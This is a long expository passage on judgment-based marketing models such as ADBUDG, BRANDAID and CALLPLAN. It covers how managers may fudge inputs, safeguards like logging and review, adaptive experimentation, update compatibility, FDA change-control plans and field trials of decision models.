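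Managers may insist on control without using it honestly, so their honesty needs separate evidence. Back-solving involves the same arithmetic whether or not it is used honestly. A manager who reports that the increase pays within the quarter only at 1.98 percent, and that he expects 1.95, exposes his assumption. If he instead enters 1.98 as his estimate and shows only the resulting profit, he disguises a decision he has already made. The directors in Phillips's case of the unsafe product exposed their assumptions because they changed them together. A director working alone could have made the same changes and shown the board only the final result.

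The manager can leave the 1.95, the estimate his boss is most likely to check, and enter an index of 1.017 for new packaging. The forecast share rises to 1.983 percent, and the quarter's profit matches what Groovy earns now. The packaging may well help, but it would also help without the extra advertising. His boss would notice the trick only by asking to see both budgets run with the same index.

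A manager can also mislead himself without intending to cheat. Little observed that MEDIAC's users questioned surprising schedules but usually accepted one that matched their expectations. If people check only the answers that surprise them, they miss errors that favour their expectations.

### What people do when they can adjust a forecast

Experiments support Little's claim that people avoid models they can't control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a maths test, and paid them up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to use its predictions unchanged, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each prediction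 by up to 10 percentiles.

People were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its predictions, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47 percent chose a model whose predictions they couldn't adjust, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68 percent when the limit was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to reduce a typical error of 17.5, so most of these people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct it. In a further study of advice from a person, the proportion who chose to use another participant's predictions similarly rose from 21 to 41 percent when they could adjust them slightly.

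Limiting the adjustments also made the predictions better. In the last round of a third experiment, people who adjusted the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own predictions. The model alone was off by 18.2. Participants chose their method in that round, so the groups may have differed in skill. But people randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than people offered free adjustment.

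These experiments provide little evidence about honesty, because the participants earned more by being accurate and had no budget to defend. The participants also changed the model's output directly, whereas Little wanted the manager to change the inputs and see what followed, which takes more understanding. None of the experiments used professional forecasters.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies. Software made a first forecast for each product, and the company's planners could then change it. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

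*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same kind of data, describes how the companies made these changes. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to review the software's forecasts, and brought promotion plans, stock figures and weather forecasts. The three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of their monthly forecasts. The retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 14 percent in one product group and 8 percent in another. The table gives the results for the changed forecasts, with the median error as a percentage of actual sales.

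| Change | Wrong direction | Error before change | Error after change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 34.4% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 28.3% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 50.6% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 20.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the direction was right about half the time, and their changes doubled the typical error. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but raised the average error from 29 to 40 percent, which suggests that a minority were badly wrong.

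This looks more like optimism than cheating. The forecasters said they aimed for accuracy, and a committee can honestly overrate its own promotion. Still, the working paper cites an earlier study in which 92 percent of forecasters at a large multinational thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts, though they were not asked in which direction. Little may be right to trust that managers want help, but that may not be enough, because a manager who wants help can still be too optimistic.

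The two sets of results seem to conflict over the size of adjustments. Dietvorst and colleagues got better predictions by keeping people close to the model, while the companies gained most from large changes. The likely reason is that the students' predictors had no information that the model lacked, whereas a planner may know about a promotion the software has no record of. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not help in such cases. A company would therefore do better to require a specific reason for each change than to limit its size. That would discourage small corrections made on a hunch. Fildes and colleagues likewise suggest leaving the forecast alone when the information behind a change is unreliable.

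### Keeping a record of the inputs

Groovy's company could ask the manager to write down his estimates before he sees any forecast, because the forecast may influence them. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who saw the model's prediction before making their own, and could change it freely, ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 19 for those who predicted without seeing it. Seeing the prediction first made people more accurate in that experiment, because the model forecast better than they did. But if Groovy's manager estimates the share after seeing what profit it will produce, his estimate is no longer independent evidence that the plan will be profitable.

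This safeguard weakens as the manager gets to know the model. After a year with ADBUDG, he will know beforehand that the increase needs a share of 1.98 percent, and because the model is easy to control, he can enter that figure as his estimate. The company can avoid this by having someone who doesn't know the threshold, perhaps a market researcher, estimate the share separately.

The program can also log every change, with the old value, the new value and the reason. A change from 1.95 to 1.98 is reasonable if a regional test has just shown a better result, but suspicious if the manager made it three minutes after a disappointing forecast and gave no reason. The log should include the runs he discarded, because a plan that is profitable in one run out of twelve is much less convincing than one that is profitable in all of them.

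A second person should then review the changes together. Suppose the manager raises his estimates of the share to 1.97 percent, the product class to 300 million units and the contribution to $0.74. These are increases of about 1, 3 and 9 percent, and a reviewer might accept any one of them alone. Together they turn a loss of $66,000 into a small gain. The reviewer should notice that every change raises the profit, since honest corrections normally include some that lower it.

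However, the line managers whom Khadpe and colleagues studied often found it too time-consuming to set out their reasoning and record conclusions as they went, and later struggled to explain their decisions. Software can save the numbers automatically, but someone still has to write the reasons. It is also unclear how much a review would help if the reviewer shared the manager's optimism, as a whole committee might have done at the retailer.

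### Counterfactual explanations

Back-solving is easy in ADBUDG because the formula is short. A machine-learning model may have hundreds of inputs and no formula that can be rearranged, but a program can search for an answer by trying different inputs. The result, called a counterfactual explanation, is the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the decision.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding two points for every $10,000 of income and subtracting three for each missed payment, and approves anyone with at least six. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment scores five, so the lender refuses the loan. With an income of $45,000, she would have scored six. Knowing this is more useful to her than the full list of weights, and a lender could give her the same explanation even if its model were too complicated to print. She would also have got the loan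 with no missed payment, but she can't change that now, so a good search for such explanations leaves out changes like this.

Which change is smallest depends on how the program measures change. In Groovy's case, the manager can make the extra advertising pay by raising the estimated share from 1.95 to 1.983 percent, an increase of 1.7 percent. The contribution or the size of the product class would have to rise by 37 percent, so a program that compares percentages will choose the share. But if the manager had entered the gain in share instead of the share itself, the gain would also have to rise by 37 percent, from 0.09 to 0.123 points. The three changes would then be equally small, even though the molasses market was the same.

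A counterfactual also describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. The pneumonia model in Caruana's work would have given many patients a lower risk if they had had asthma. This is true of the model and would help a doctor find its error, but it is useless as advice to a patient. The applicant who learns that $45,000 would have been enough also has a reason to overstate her income, just as Groovy's manager has a reason to type 1.98. The lender can check her income by asking for payslips, but the manager has no document that shows how customers would respond to a budget he has never tried.

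### Editing a learned model

A doctor who finds an error like the asthma pattern needs to change the model, because changing one patient's inputs won't fix it. GAM Changer is a program for editing generalized additive models. The expert selects part of one factor's curve on the screen and can flatten it, smooth it or force it to only rise. The program shows how the edit affects the model's accuracy and which cases it changes, and it keeps a history of edits that the expert can annotate or undo.

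In the pneumonia model, a doctor could set the effect of asthma to zero or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting asthma from the data and refitting the model is less safe, because other factors correlated with asthma might then pick up part of the same pattern.

Editing recreates the fudging problem on a larger scale, since one edit affects every later patient. Accuracy on past cases is a poor safeguard. The asthma edit would make the model fit past patients worse, because those with asthma did die less often, but so would editing a curve to match a doctor's mistaken belief. Someone has to judge the medical reason for the edit, so the notes in the history matter as much as the accuracy figures.

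### From typed questions to conversation

All this steering depends on Little's sixth criterion, ease of communication. Little thought that a good conversational program saves time and lets users learn how the model behaves by using it.

ADBUDG displayed questions in fixed wording and the manager answered with numbers. His answers could hardly be misinterpreted, but he could only ask for what Little had anticipated. In 2004, Little imagined a much freer system called SuperGoogle. A manager planning to launch a medical stent in Europe would type in a scenario, his assumptions and his questions. The system would search the web and the company's databases, run models and suggest options, and he would direct it by changing the scenario. Little thought such a dialogue could look simple to the user even with complicated statistics underneath, provided that someone had separately shown the models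 were valid.

Language models now make part of this possible. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes how a planner can ask what a 15 percent rise in demand would cost, or whether the company could still meet all its orders if it closed a factory. The language model translates the question into code that makes a small change to the company's existing planning model. Conventional optimization software then calculates a new plan, and the language model puts the result into words. The figures therefore come from the planning model, and the main risk is that the language model makes the wrong change to it.

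A manager can easily deceive himself with an ordinary question. If Groovy's manager asks what happens if he raises second-quarter advertising by half, he might mean a 50% increase over his present $486,000, to $729,000, or over the $606,000 already in the second-quarter plan, to $909,000. Both versions run without an error message and give a believable share.

Gathani and colleagues tested how often such mistakes happen. They wrote 405 what-if questions about five datasets, recorded what each question was meant to ask, and had three language models turn a selection of the questions directly into interactive screens with sliders and charts. Depending on the model, 17 to 45 percent of the attempts produced nothing that worked. The working screens left out or misstated the aim of the question in up to 77.5 percent of the cases where this applied, and got its constraints wrong in up to 58.2 percent.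 A user could move the sliders and see sensible-looking results, but would have had to read the code to find the mistake.

Their remedy was to have the language model first write a short specification of the aim, the constraints and the part of the data to use. For Groovy, the specification might be to raise second-quarter advertising to $909,000, keep everything else as planned and report profit for the year. A manager who had meant $729,000 could see the mistake at once. The specifications were correct in 52 percent of cases at first, and in 80 percent after a round of repairs for known kinds of error. One in five was still wrong, so the user has to read the specification before trusting the answer.

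*VeriSimpl* (2026) adds a different check for optimization models written by language models. The optimization software generates simplified versions of the problem that are easy enough for the language model to reason about. These help reveal when the full version doesn't match the request, and they improved accuracy on several benchmarks. Groovy's manager can run a similar check by asking a question whose answer he knows. If he keeps advertising at $486,000 in a normal quarter, the share should stay at 1.86 percent. Any other answer means the program has interpreted his question incorrectly or changed something else.

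A single question is often a poor description of what the user wants. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studies a simplified version of a problem from San Francisco, where the school district wanted to assign ten schools to three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. A head teacher may know only that families dislike early starts, and may discover other objections after seeing a proposed schedule. In nearly 3,500 simulated conversations, the user got the best possible schedule for his preferences 65 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent after a single exchange. This fits Little's remark that almost nobody decides after the first run.

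The users in these conversations were also language models, each with a hidden formula for rating schedules. This let the researchers score the results exactly, but a real head teacher may change his mind about what matters, or accept a poor schedule because the explanation sounds convincing. Drossman and colleagues found that assistants with tools and instructions built for school scheduling did better than general chatbots, which sometimes made silent errors when they wrote their own code. The gap narrowed with newer models, up to GPT-5, and today's stronger models may have narrowed it further.

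Conversation makes it easier both to steer a model honestly and to fudge it. Groovy's manager can ask what would have to be true for the extra $243,000 to pay this quarter and get the answer, 1.98 percent, without doing any algebra. He can also ask for reasonable-looking assumptions that make it pay and copy them into his plan. But he has to type that request, so a reviewer can read it if the company keeps the transcript.

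## Adaptiveness: updating the model as evidence comes in

If Groovy's manager lowers his estimate from 1.95 to 1.92 percent after a regional test, he is applying Little's fourth criterion, adaptiveness, even though the change in the log looks much like one made to get the answer he wanted. It is harder to decide how much of the model a new result should change.

The smallest change is to enter new data. If Groovy's share is 1.90 percent, the manager enters that as the starting share for the next forecast and leaves the response curve alone. If the results suggest that customers respond less to advertising than he thought, he changes a parameter. If a rival has begun cutting its price every quarter, he may need to change the model's structure by adding an equation for the rival's price.

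When only the data change, what the manager has learned about the model still applies. When the parameters change, he has to relearn how large the effects are, and when the structure changes, he may have to relearn which inputs matter. That is a reason to try the smaller changes first. But a manager can keep using a badly structured model for years by adjusting its parameters. If he has to lower the same index every quarter, the model is probably missing something.

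### A brand plan after one bad quarter

In the working paper, Little describes how one product manager revised his plan during the year. Little's group had already adjusted the model until it reproduced the forecasts in the annual plan. First-quarter sales then came in well below the forecast, and the company had spent less on media than planned.

The group reran the model with the amount the company had actually spent. The lower spending explained only part of the shortfall. Either advertising had a stronger effect than the manager had assumed, or something else had hurt sales. He thought other factors were the more likely cause and saw no reason to expect them to go away. The group therefore left the advertising curve alone, lowered the index for non-advertising effects until it accounted for the shortfall, and kept it there for the rest of the year. The model's forecast for the original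 plan was now rather pessimistic.

Meanwhile, the company cut advertising for the rest of the year because sales and profit were weak. It approved new packaging and a new price from the third quarter, and moved a promotion from the second quarter to the third to support them. A test in two areas had also shown that one version of the advertising worked better, so the company planned to use it nationally in the fourth quarter. The group took the new copy index from that test. Given these changes and a rough plan for the following year, the model predicted a significant improvement. Its results also favored moving some advertising between quarters, which the company did. The quarterly review included a final run.

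Attributing the shortfall to other factors is the doubtful step. Suppose Groovy's manager plans to spend $486,000 and expects a share of 1.86 percent, but spends only $243,000 and gets 1.70 percent. The model predicts 1.79 percent for that budget, so it explains 0.07 of the 0.16-point shortfall. If he attributes the rest to other factors, he sets the index to 0.95 and expects weaker sales whatever he spends. If he attributes it to the advertising cut, he has to lower his estimate of the share without advertising, because that estimate, 1.77 percent, is higher than the actual result. With the new curve, he would have a stronger reason to restore the budget.

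One quarter's national sales fit both explanations. The company in Little's account cut its advertising further, which would have been an expensive mistake if the earlier cut had caused the whole shortfall. Regional figures might have shown which explanation was right. If sales fell just as much in regions where the company kept up its advertising, the earlier cut probably didn't cause the shortfall.

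### Tracking and BRANDAID's five stages

Little believed that a company should judge a model mainly by tracking, which means comparing its predictions with what happened. Managers normally forecast when they make decisions, so each decision comes with a prediction to check. When the prediction and the outcome differ, as they usually will, the company has to find out why and correct the model's parameters or perhaps its structure. This is easier if the model contains observable quantities, such as market share.

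*BRANDAID* makes tracking the third of five stages of calibration. For Groovy, the stages might go as follows:

1. Judgment. The manager answers the questions about market share.
2. Analysis of historical data. An analyst checks his answers against past sales and advertising.
3. Tracking. The company compares each quarter's forecast with the result.
4. Field measurement. The company raises advertising in a few regions and measures the effect.
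5. Adaptive control. The company keeps some regions above and below its normal spending all the time, and uses the results to reset the budget.

The manager can use the model from the first stage, and the company can wait to pay for better evidence until it knows which estimates matter.

During Little's three-year case study of *BRANDAID*, unexpected events kept interrupting the planned work, and his list of continuing tasks includes "firefighting" alongside tracking, updating and re-use. The company came to use the model for annual planning and day-to-day operations. It also used the model for monitoring, with managers comparing predicted and actual sales to see where to look for marketing problems. A company that watched its sales closely without a model might have found some of the same problems, but it would have had a less precise idea of what sales to expect.

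Updating can hide the problems that this kind of monitoring is meant to reveal. Suppose several supermarkets stop stocking Groovy's large jar, and the brand's share falls 5 percent below the forecast. If the manager simply lowers the index to 0.95, the next forecast will be accurate and nobody will check the shelves. He should look for the cause before he changes the index, and the company should keep the original forecast.

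A manager can also update the model too readily. If his forecasts are typically off by 0.03 points, a miss of 0.02 is weak evidence about the market. If he changes the curve after every such miss, he will mostly be reacting to chance.

### Weighing a test against a judgment

Suppose Groovy's manager puts the standard error (the typical size of his error) of his 1.95 percent estimate at 0.03 points. The company then runs a field test of 50 percent more advertising, which gives 1.91 percent with a standard error of 0.02. The weighting formula used for priors in marketing mix models combines the two:

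revised share = (1.95 / 0.03² + 1.91 / 0.02²) / (1 / 0.03² + 1 / 0.02²) = 1.922%

revised standard error = 1 / √(1 / 0.03² + 1 / 0.02²) = 0.017

The test gets 69 percent of the weight. To redraw the curve, the program repeats the earlier calculation of g. The new share is 0.152 points above the minimum, or 0.317 of the range, so

1.5ᵍ = 4.333 × 0.317 / 0.683 = 2.014, which gives g = log 2.014 / log 1.5 = 1.73

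(The program should use the unrounded share, because exactly 1.92 would give 1.67.) The table shows what changes. As before, each budget applies for one quarter, and profit covers four quarters relative to the present budget.

| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Share with 50% more advertising | 1.95% | 1.92% |
| g | 2.36 | 1.73 |
| Change in profit, 50% more advertising | +$417,000 | +$214,000 |
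| Change in profit, double the advertising | +$761,000 | +$378,000 |
| Best budget | About 3 times present | About 3 times present |

The test halves the expected gain from a larger budget but hardly changes which budget looks best. It adds no direct support for tripling the advertising, which is still far outside the tested range.

The manager is now more certain of the share, but slightly less certain that the increase will break even over four quarters, which requires a share of at least 1.893 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the test raised the chance of falling short from about 3 percent to about 4 percent, because the revised estimate is closer to the break-even point, even though its error is smaller.

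The formula assumes that the errors in the judgment and the test are unrelated. If the manager had seen early test results before he settled on 1.95, the company would be counting some of the evidence twice. The formula also assumes that both numbers measure the same thing. The gap of 0.04 points between them is not unusual, since their errors would typically produce a gap of 0.036.

But if the test had given 1.80 percent, the gap would be more than four times the typical size. The formula would still return an average of 1.85 percent, which is below Groovy's present share, so ADBUDG would draw a curve on which advertising loses customers. Before using any average, the manager would need to find out whether the test went wrong, his judgment was badly off, or the model lacks something important.

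Estimates also go out of date. If the true response typically shifts by 0.02 points a quarter, the revised standard error of 0.017 grows to 0.026 by the next quarter. A second test as precise as the first should then get 63 percent of the weight, compared with 41 percent in a market that never changed.

### Experimenting to keep learning

A company that expects its market to change therefore has a reason to keep testing indefinitely. *A Model of Adaptive Control of Promotional Spending* (Little, 1965; published as an article in 1966) works out how such a company could set its promotion budget. Each period, the company spends a little more than its normal rate in some markets and a little less in others. The difference in sales between the two groups shows whether the extra spending was profitable, and the company adjusts the national rate accordingly.

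In Little's model, yearly sales per household are

s = α + βx − γx²

where x is promotional spending per household, α is sales without promotion, β is the initial strength of the response and γ determines how quickly returns diminish. He let β drift from period to period, with some tendency to return to its long-run average. If m is the profit on each dollar of sales before promotion costs, the most profitable rate is

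best rate = (mβ − 1) / (2mγ)

The company doesn't know β, so it uses the experiment to correct its current rate:

new rate = old rate + k × (m × extra sales − extra spending)

Here the extra sales and spending are the differences between the high and low markets. The constant k determines how strongly the company reacts to one experiment. It is smaller when the experiment is less precise, so that past evidence counts for more.

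Little's example is a company with sales of about $25 million a year in 1,000 markets. It spends $1.5 million on promotion, or 3 cents per household, and m is one third. The best design sets the promotion rate 25 percent above normal in 30 markets and 25 percent below normal in another 30, a difference of 1.5 cents per household. Suppose sales per household are 6 cents higher in the high-rate markets. The extra 1.5 cents of spending then brings in 2 cents of profit, a net gain of half a cent. With Little's figures k is 0.554, so the company raises its rate by 0.28 cents, to 3.28 cents. If the difference in sales had been only 3 cents, it would have lowered the rate by the same amount.

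This learning costs money because the company deliberately spends the wrong amount in 60 markets. Little put the cost at $5,700 a year. The company loses another $18,500 because it still doesn't know the response exactly and reacts to changes one period late. A larger experiment would reduce the second loss but increase the first, so Little chose the size that minimizes the total. The exact size isn't critical, since halving the number of test markets raises the total loss only from $24,200 to $25,500.

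He then tested the system in markets that behaved differently from the one he had designed it for. The table gives the expected yearly loss compared with a company that always knows the response perfectly.

| Market | Adaptive system | Fixed at the long-run best rate | Fixed 50% too high or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response drifts, as designed | $24,200 | $54,700 | $430,000 |
| Response never changes | $11,000 | 0 | $375,000 |
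| Response varies but does not drift | $25,800 | $10,400 | $386,000 |
| Returns diminish a quarter as fast | $75,000 | $219,000 | $312,000 |

A fixed budget beats the adaptive system in the second and third rows, but only if the company happens to choose the right one. Even in a market that never changes, the budget would have to be within about 9 percent of the best rate to lose less than the adaptive system. Small errors cost little because the loss grows with the square of the error. By Little's formula, a 10 percent error costs $15,000 a year and a 50 percent error costs $375,000.

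Little's model leaves out carry-over, the effect of advertising on later sales. Groovy's extra advertising pays for itself only over several quarters, so a system that counted only the same quarter's sales would cut the budget. To avoid this, Groovy would have to keep the test markets at their higher advertising rate for longer or add later sales to the calculation.

The system also requires managers to accept a number that the evidence supports only weakly. Little observed that some people prefer the "pseudo-certainty" of a plan that someone defends as exactly right, even if last year's plan was quite different. A manager can override the rule when it calls for a large change, but Little preferred to limit each change in advance, to perhaps 15 or 20 percent, because the company can study the limit's effect before it needs one.

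### Do managers experiment?

Kolsarici, Vakratsas and Naik (2020), in *The Anatomy of the Advertising Budget Decision*, looked for signs of this behaviour in the sales and advertising records of eight brands of hybrid cars, beer and yogurt. They drew on dual control theory, which deals with decisions that have to earn a return and produce information at the same time. On this theory, a manager should spend more than the most profitable amount when he is unsure how well advertising works, and the extra should grow with his uncertainty:

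analytical budget = baseline + constant × variance of the estimated advertising effect

Their full model adds two rules of thumb, setting the budget as a percentage of sales and matching competitors. It estimates how much each part contributed to a brand's actual spending. For all eight brands, spending rose with uncertainty about the effect of advertising. Managers also used the rules of thumb, in proportions that varied by brand.

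This is useful evidence because earlier research mostly asked managers how they set budgets, and Kolsarici and colleagues point out that managers may prefer to sound analytical. But the evidence doesn't establish that the managers meant to learn. A nervous manager might spend more in an uncertain market to protect the brand, which would produce the same pattern. The uncertainty is also the model's estimate, which may differ from what the manager felt at the time.

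Raising spending everywhere is a much weaker experiment than Little's. A national increase can coincide with a seasonal rise in sales, whereas Little's high-spending and low-spending markets face the same season. The cuts in some markets also offset the increases in others, so the company can learn without a larger total budget. Kolsarici and colleagues recognize that changes in a national budget are not random, and their model tries to account for this. They also consider ordinary field experiments limited because these measure the effect only at one time and in the regions tested.

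In their simulations, brands in categories with very uncertain advertising effects could raise revenue by 10 percent or more by putting more emphasis on experimentation. They would still have to subtract the cost of the extra advertising to know whether profit had risen.

### Updates that upset users' expectations

An update can improve a model and still make its users' decisions worse. People who work with a model for months learn where it goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete.

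Suppose a planner uses a program to make 100 sales forecasts, 20 of them for weeks with a promotion. The program gets all 80 ordinary weeks right and all 20 promotion weeks wrong. She has noticed this, so she overrides it in promotion weeks and gets 15 of them right. Together they get 95 right. The supplier then installs a new version that gets all the promotion weeks right but only 70 of the ordinary ones. The program's own score rises from 80 to 90, but the planner still overrides it in promotion weeks and trusts it in ordinary ones, so the joint score falls to 85. If she learns to trust it everywhere, they get 90, which is still below the original 95. To do better, she would have to find out which ordinary weeks the new version gets wrong.

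In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that a more accurate update could reduce the joint performance of person and system when it introduced errors in cases where users had learned to trust the system. They measured an update's compatibility as the proportion of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the planner's case, that is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent.

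They tested standard machine-learning methods on three high-stakes prediction tasks and found that the methods did not produce compatible updates by default. To fix this, they added a penalty during retraining for errors that the old version did not make. The builder can raise the penalty to protect users' expectations or lower it to gain accuracy. A very high penalty could be a mistake if the old version was poor, because users would keep a familiar system that makes many avoidable errors.

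Groovy's manager faces a milder version of this after the field test, because the forecast gain from a 50 percent increase in advertising is now about half what he remembers. ADBUDG has only one advertising curve, so the program could show him the old and new forecasts for a few familiar budgets. A system with thousands of parameters needs more testing to find where its behaviour has changed.

### Change plans for medical AI

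A regulator that approves a system has a similar problem, because it has examined one version and the manufacturer may want to install another. Without some arrangement for updates, the manufacturer must either leave a known weakness in place or apply for approval again.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers plan updates to medical devices that use AI through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes its intended updates when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one. The agency recommends that a plan describe the modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, 2025).

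For example, a manufacturer might sell a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. Using the program to look for tumours would fall outside the plan.

The FDA published a draft of its guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). It reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), manufacturers can include a plan in any of the three main kinds of application: premarket approval, for the riskiest devices; the 510(k) route, for devices similar to ones already on sale;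 and De Novo, for new kinds of device with lower risk. The guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and specifies which modifications still require a new submission.

Writing the tests in advance makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose whichever test its new version passes, much as Groovy's manager should record his estimates before he sees the profit. But the manufacturer can only plan for changes it foresees, so a surprising failure may still lead to a new application. The planner's update would have passed a test of the program's accuracy alone, because it raised the program's score by 10, even though it lowered the joint score by 10. To catch this, the manufacturer would have to test the new version with people who had learned to work with the old one.

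## Field and laboratory tests with managers

A company can find out whether a model improves decisions by giving it to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the results. In his 2004 commentary, Little listed four studies that tested models containing managers' judgments. Two were experiments inside companies, and in both, decisions were better with the model. The other two took place in laboratories and had conflicting results. In one, people made worse decisions with the model than without it.

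### CALLPLAN and the United Airlines trial

*CALLPLAN* (Lodish, 1971) describes an interactive program for dividing a salesman's time among his customers. The salesman estimates how much each account would contribute to profit at different numbers of calls, and the program can fit a curve through his estimates, as ADBUDG does for advertising. It then searches for the schedule with the highest total expected contribution that fits into his working hours, allowing for travel and the length of each call.

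Suppose a salesman has three accounts, all equally far away, and time for six calls a month. He expects these monthly contributions, in thousands of dollars, and thinks a fifth call on any account would add nothing:

| Calls | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 31 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 | 22 | 18 | 32 |
| 4 | 23 | 21 | 32 |

If the salesman calls on each account twice, he expects $64,000. By his own figures, the best schedule is two calls on A, four on B and none on C, which would bring $71,000. C gets no calls because it buys almost as much without them, even though it is his largest customer.

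He may well distrust advice to stop visiting his largest customer. If he reconsiders what C would do without any calls and lowers that estimate from 30 to 25, the best schedule becomes two calls on A, three on B and one on C, for $69,000.

In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Model Based Salesman's Planning System*, Fudge and Lodish (1977) tested CALLPLAN with United Airlines salesmen in New York and San Francisco. Local managers sorted twenty salesmen into ten pairs with similar personal characteristics, territories, revenue and mix of accounts. One member of each pair, chosen at random, used CALLPLAN. In each city, four of the users sold passenger travel and one sold cargo. The other ten salesmen knew they were in an experiment and estimated their expected sales by hand. After six months, the average CALLPLAN user had 8.1 percent higher sales than his counterpart.

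This is a well-designed trial for its size. The random choice kept the keenest salesmen from selecting themselves, and the hand estimates make it less likely that users sold more only because they had to think about each account. Fudge and Lodish report that the users were sceptical at first but came to see that they controlled the system. That fits Little's third criterion, though the trial did not include a version that users couldn't control.

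The size of the gain is uncertain. Fudge and Lodish give a t statistic of 2.42, which is the average difference (8.1 percent) divided by its standard error, so the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points. With ten pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 15.7 percent. CALLPLAN probably helped, but the benefit could be trivial or very large.

The users also received training, which may have encouraged them to work harder. The people who ran the trial had an interest in the result, since Lodish had built CALLPLAN and was affiliated with the firm Management Decision Systems, and Fudge worked for United.

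The other company experiment Little lists is Franz Edelman's 1965 test of a competitive bidding model. A bidder must weigh the profit from a higher price against the smaller chance of winning the contract. Suppose a job would cost $100,000, and a manager gives a bid of $110,000 a 70 percent chance of winning, $120,000 a 40 percent chance and $130,000 a 20 percent chance. The expected profits are $7,000, $8,000 and $6,000, so he should bid $120,000. If the true chance of winning at $120,000 is 30 percent, the expected profit from that bid falls to $6,000 and he should bid $110,000. Little reports that the model improved decisions in Edelman's test but gives no figures, so the United trial is stronger evidence.

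### ADBUDG in the laboratory

Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin (1979), in *Judgment Based Marketing Decision Models*, tested whether people can supply the numbers that ADBUDG needs. The participants had experience of only a limited part of a curved response function, and they could not accurately predict responses in the unfamiliar parts or estimate the curve's parameters there. In some situations, using the model led to poorer decisions. Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues (2001), in *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations*, summarize the outcome more bluntly, saying that the participants made better decisions before they were introduced to ADBUDG and that using it did not improve their parameter estimates.

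Groovy's manager would have the same difficulty if he had only seen budgets within 20 percent of the current one. The table compares his original curve with another ADBUDG curve that has a minimum of 1.60 percent, a maximum of 2.00 percent and an exponent g of 1.90.

| Advertising | Original curve | Alternative curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77% | 1.60% |
| 80% of present | 1.83% | 1.82% |
| Present budget | 1.86% | 1.86% |
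| 120% of present | 1.90% | 1.89% |
| Double | 2.03% | 1.95% |
| Saturation | 2.25% | 2.00% |

Within the familiar range, the curves always differ by less than 0.01 points. If quarterly shares typically vary by 0.03 points for other reasons, the manager would need about 55 quarters at 80 percent of the present budget to tell the curves apart, even ignoring carry-over. But doubling the budget for one quarter gains $761,000 over four quarters on the original curve and only about $85,000 on the alternative. Part of that difference arises because the lower minimum also implies that share decays faster.

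In their *Commentary on "Judgment Based Marketing Decision Models"*, Little and Lodish (1981) agreed with several of Chakravarti and colleagues' conclusions about judgment-based models but questioned whether the experiments could show that the models do harm. A key part of the laboratory task was to estimate five parameters from six to 18 observations of advertising and market share, with no other information about the market. In Little and Lodish's field experience, managers drew on many sources of information and knew their market and customers in detail.

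The reply is a good reason not to assume that managers would do as badly as the participants. It is a weaker reason when the budget changes a lot, because a manager may know his customers well and still have no idea how they would respond to three times as much advertising, which nobody has tried. The reply also does not explain why participants did worse with the model when they could have ignored it. They may have given its precise-looking output more weight than their estimates deserved.

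The size of the harm is also uncertain, for two reasons. Chakravarti and colleagues describe their design as quasi-experimental, which usually means it lacks full random assignment. Lilien and colleagues thought the simulated market, which included carry-over, was too complex.

### Why the results conflict

The laboratory setting alone can't explain the poor results, because McIntyre (1982), in *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Judgment-Based Marketing Models*, found a benefit in a laboratory too. In the main experiment, 96 participants divided resources among units. McIntyre varied the number of units and how noisy the market was, and recorded the participants' mathematical ability, cognitive style and time spent on the task. The model improved decisions on a broad range of measures, especially profit.

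According to Lilien and colleagues, participants allocated an advertising budget in a market with no carry-over. Those who used CALLPLAN earned higher and steadier profits than those without it, but predicted sales no better. This suggests that the model helped mainly with the calculation, so people made better use of what they already knew about the market.

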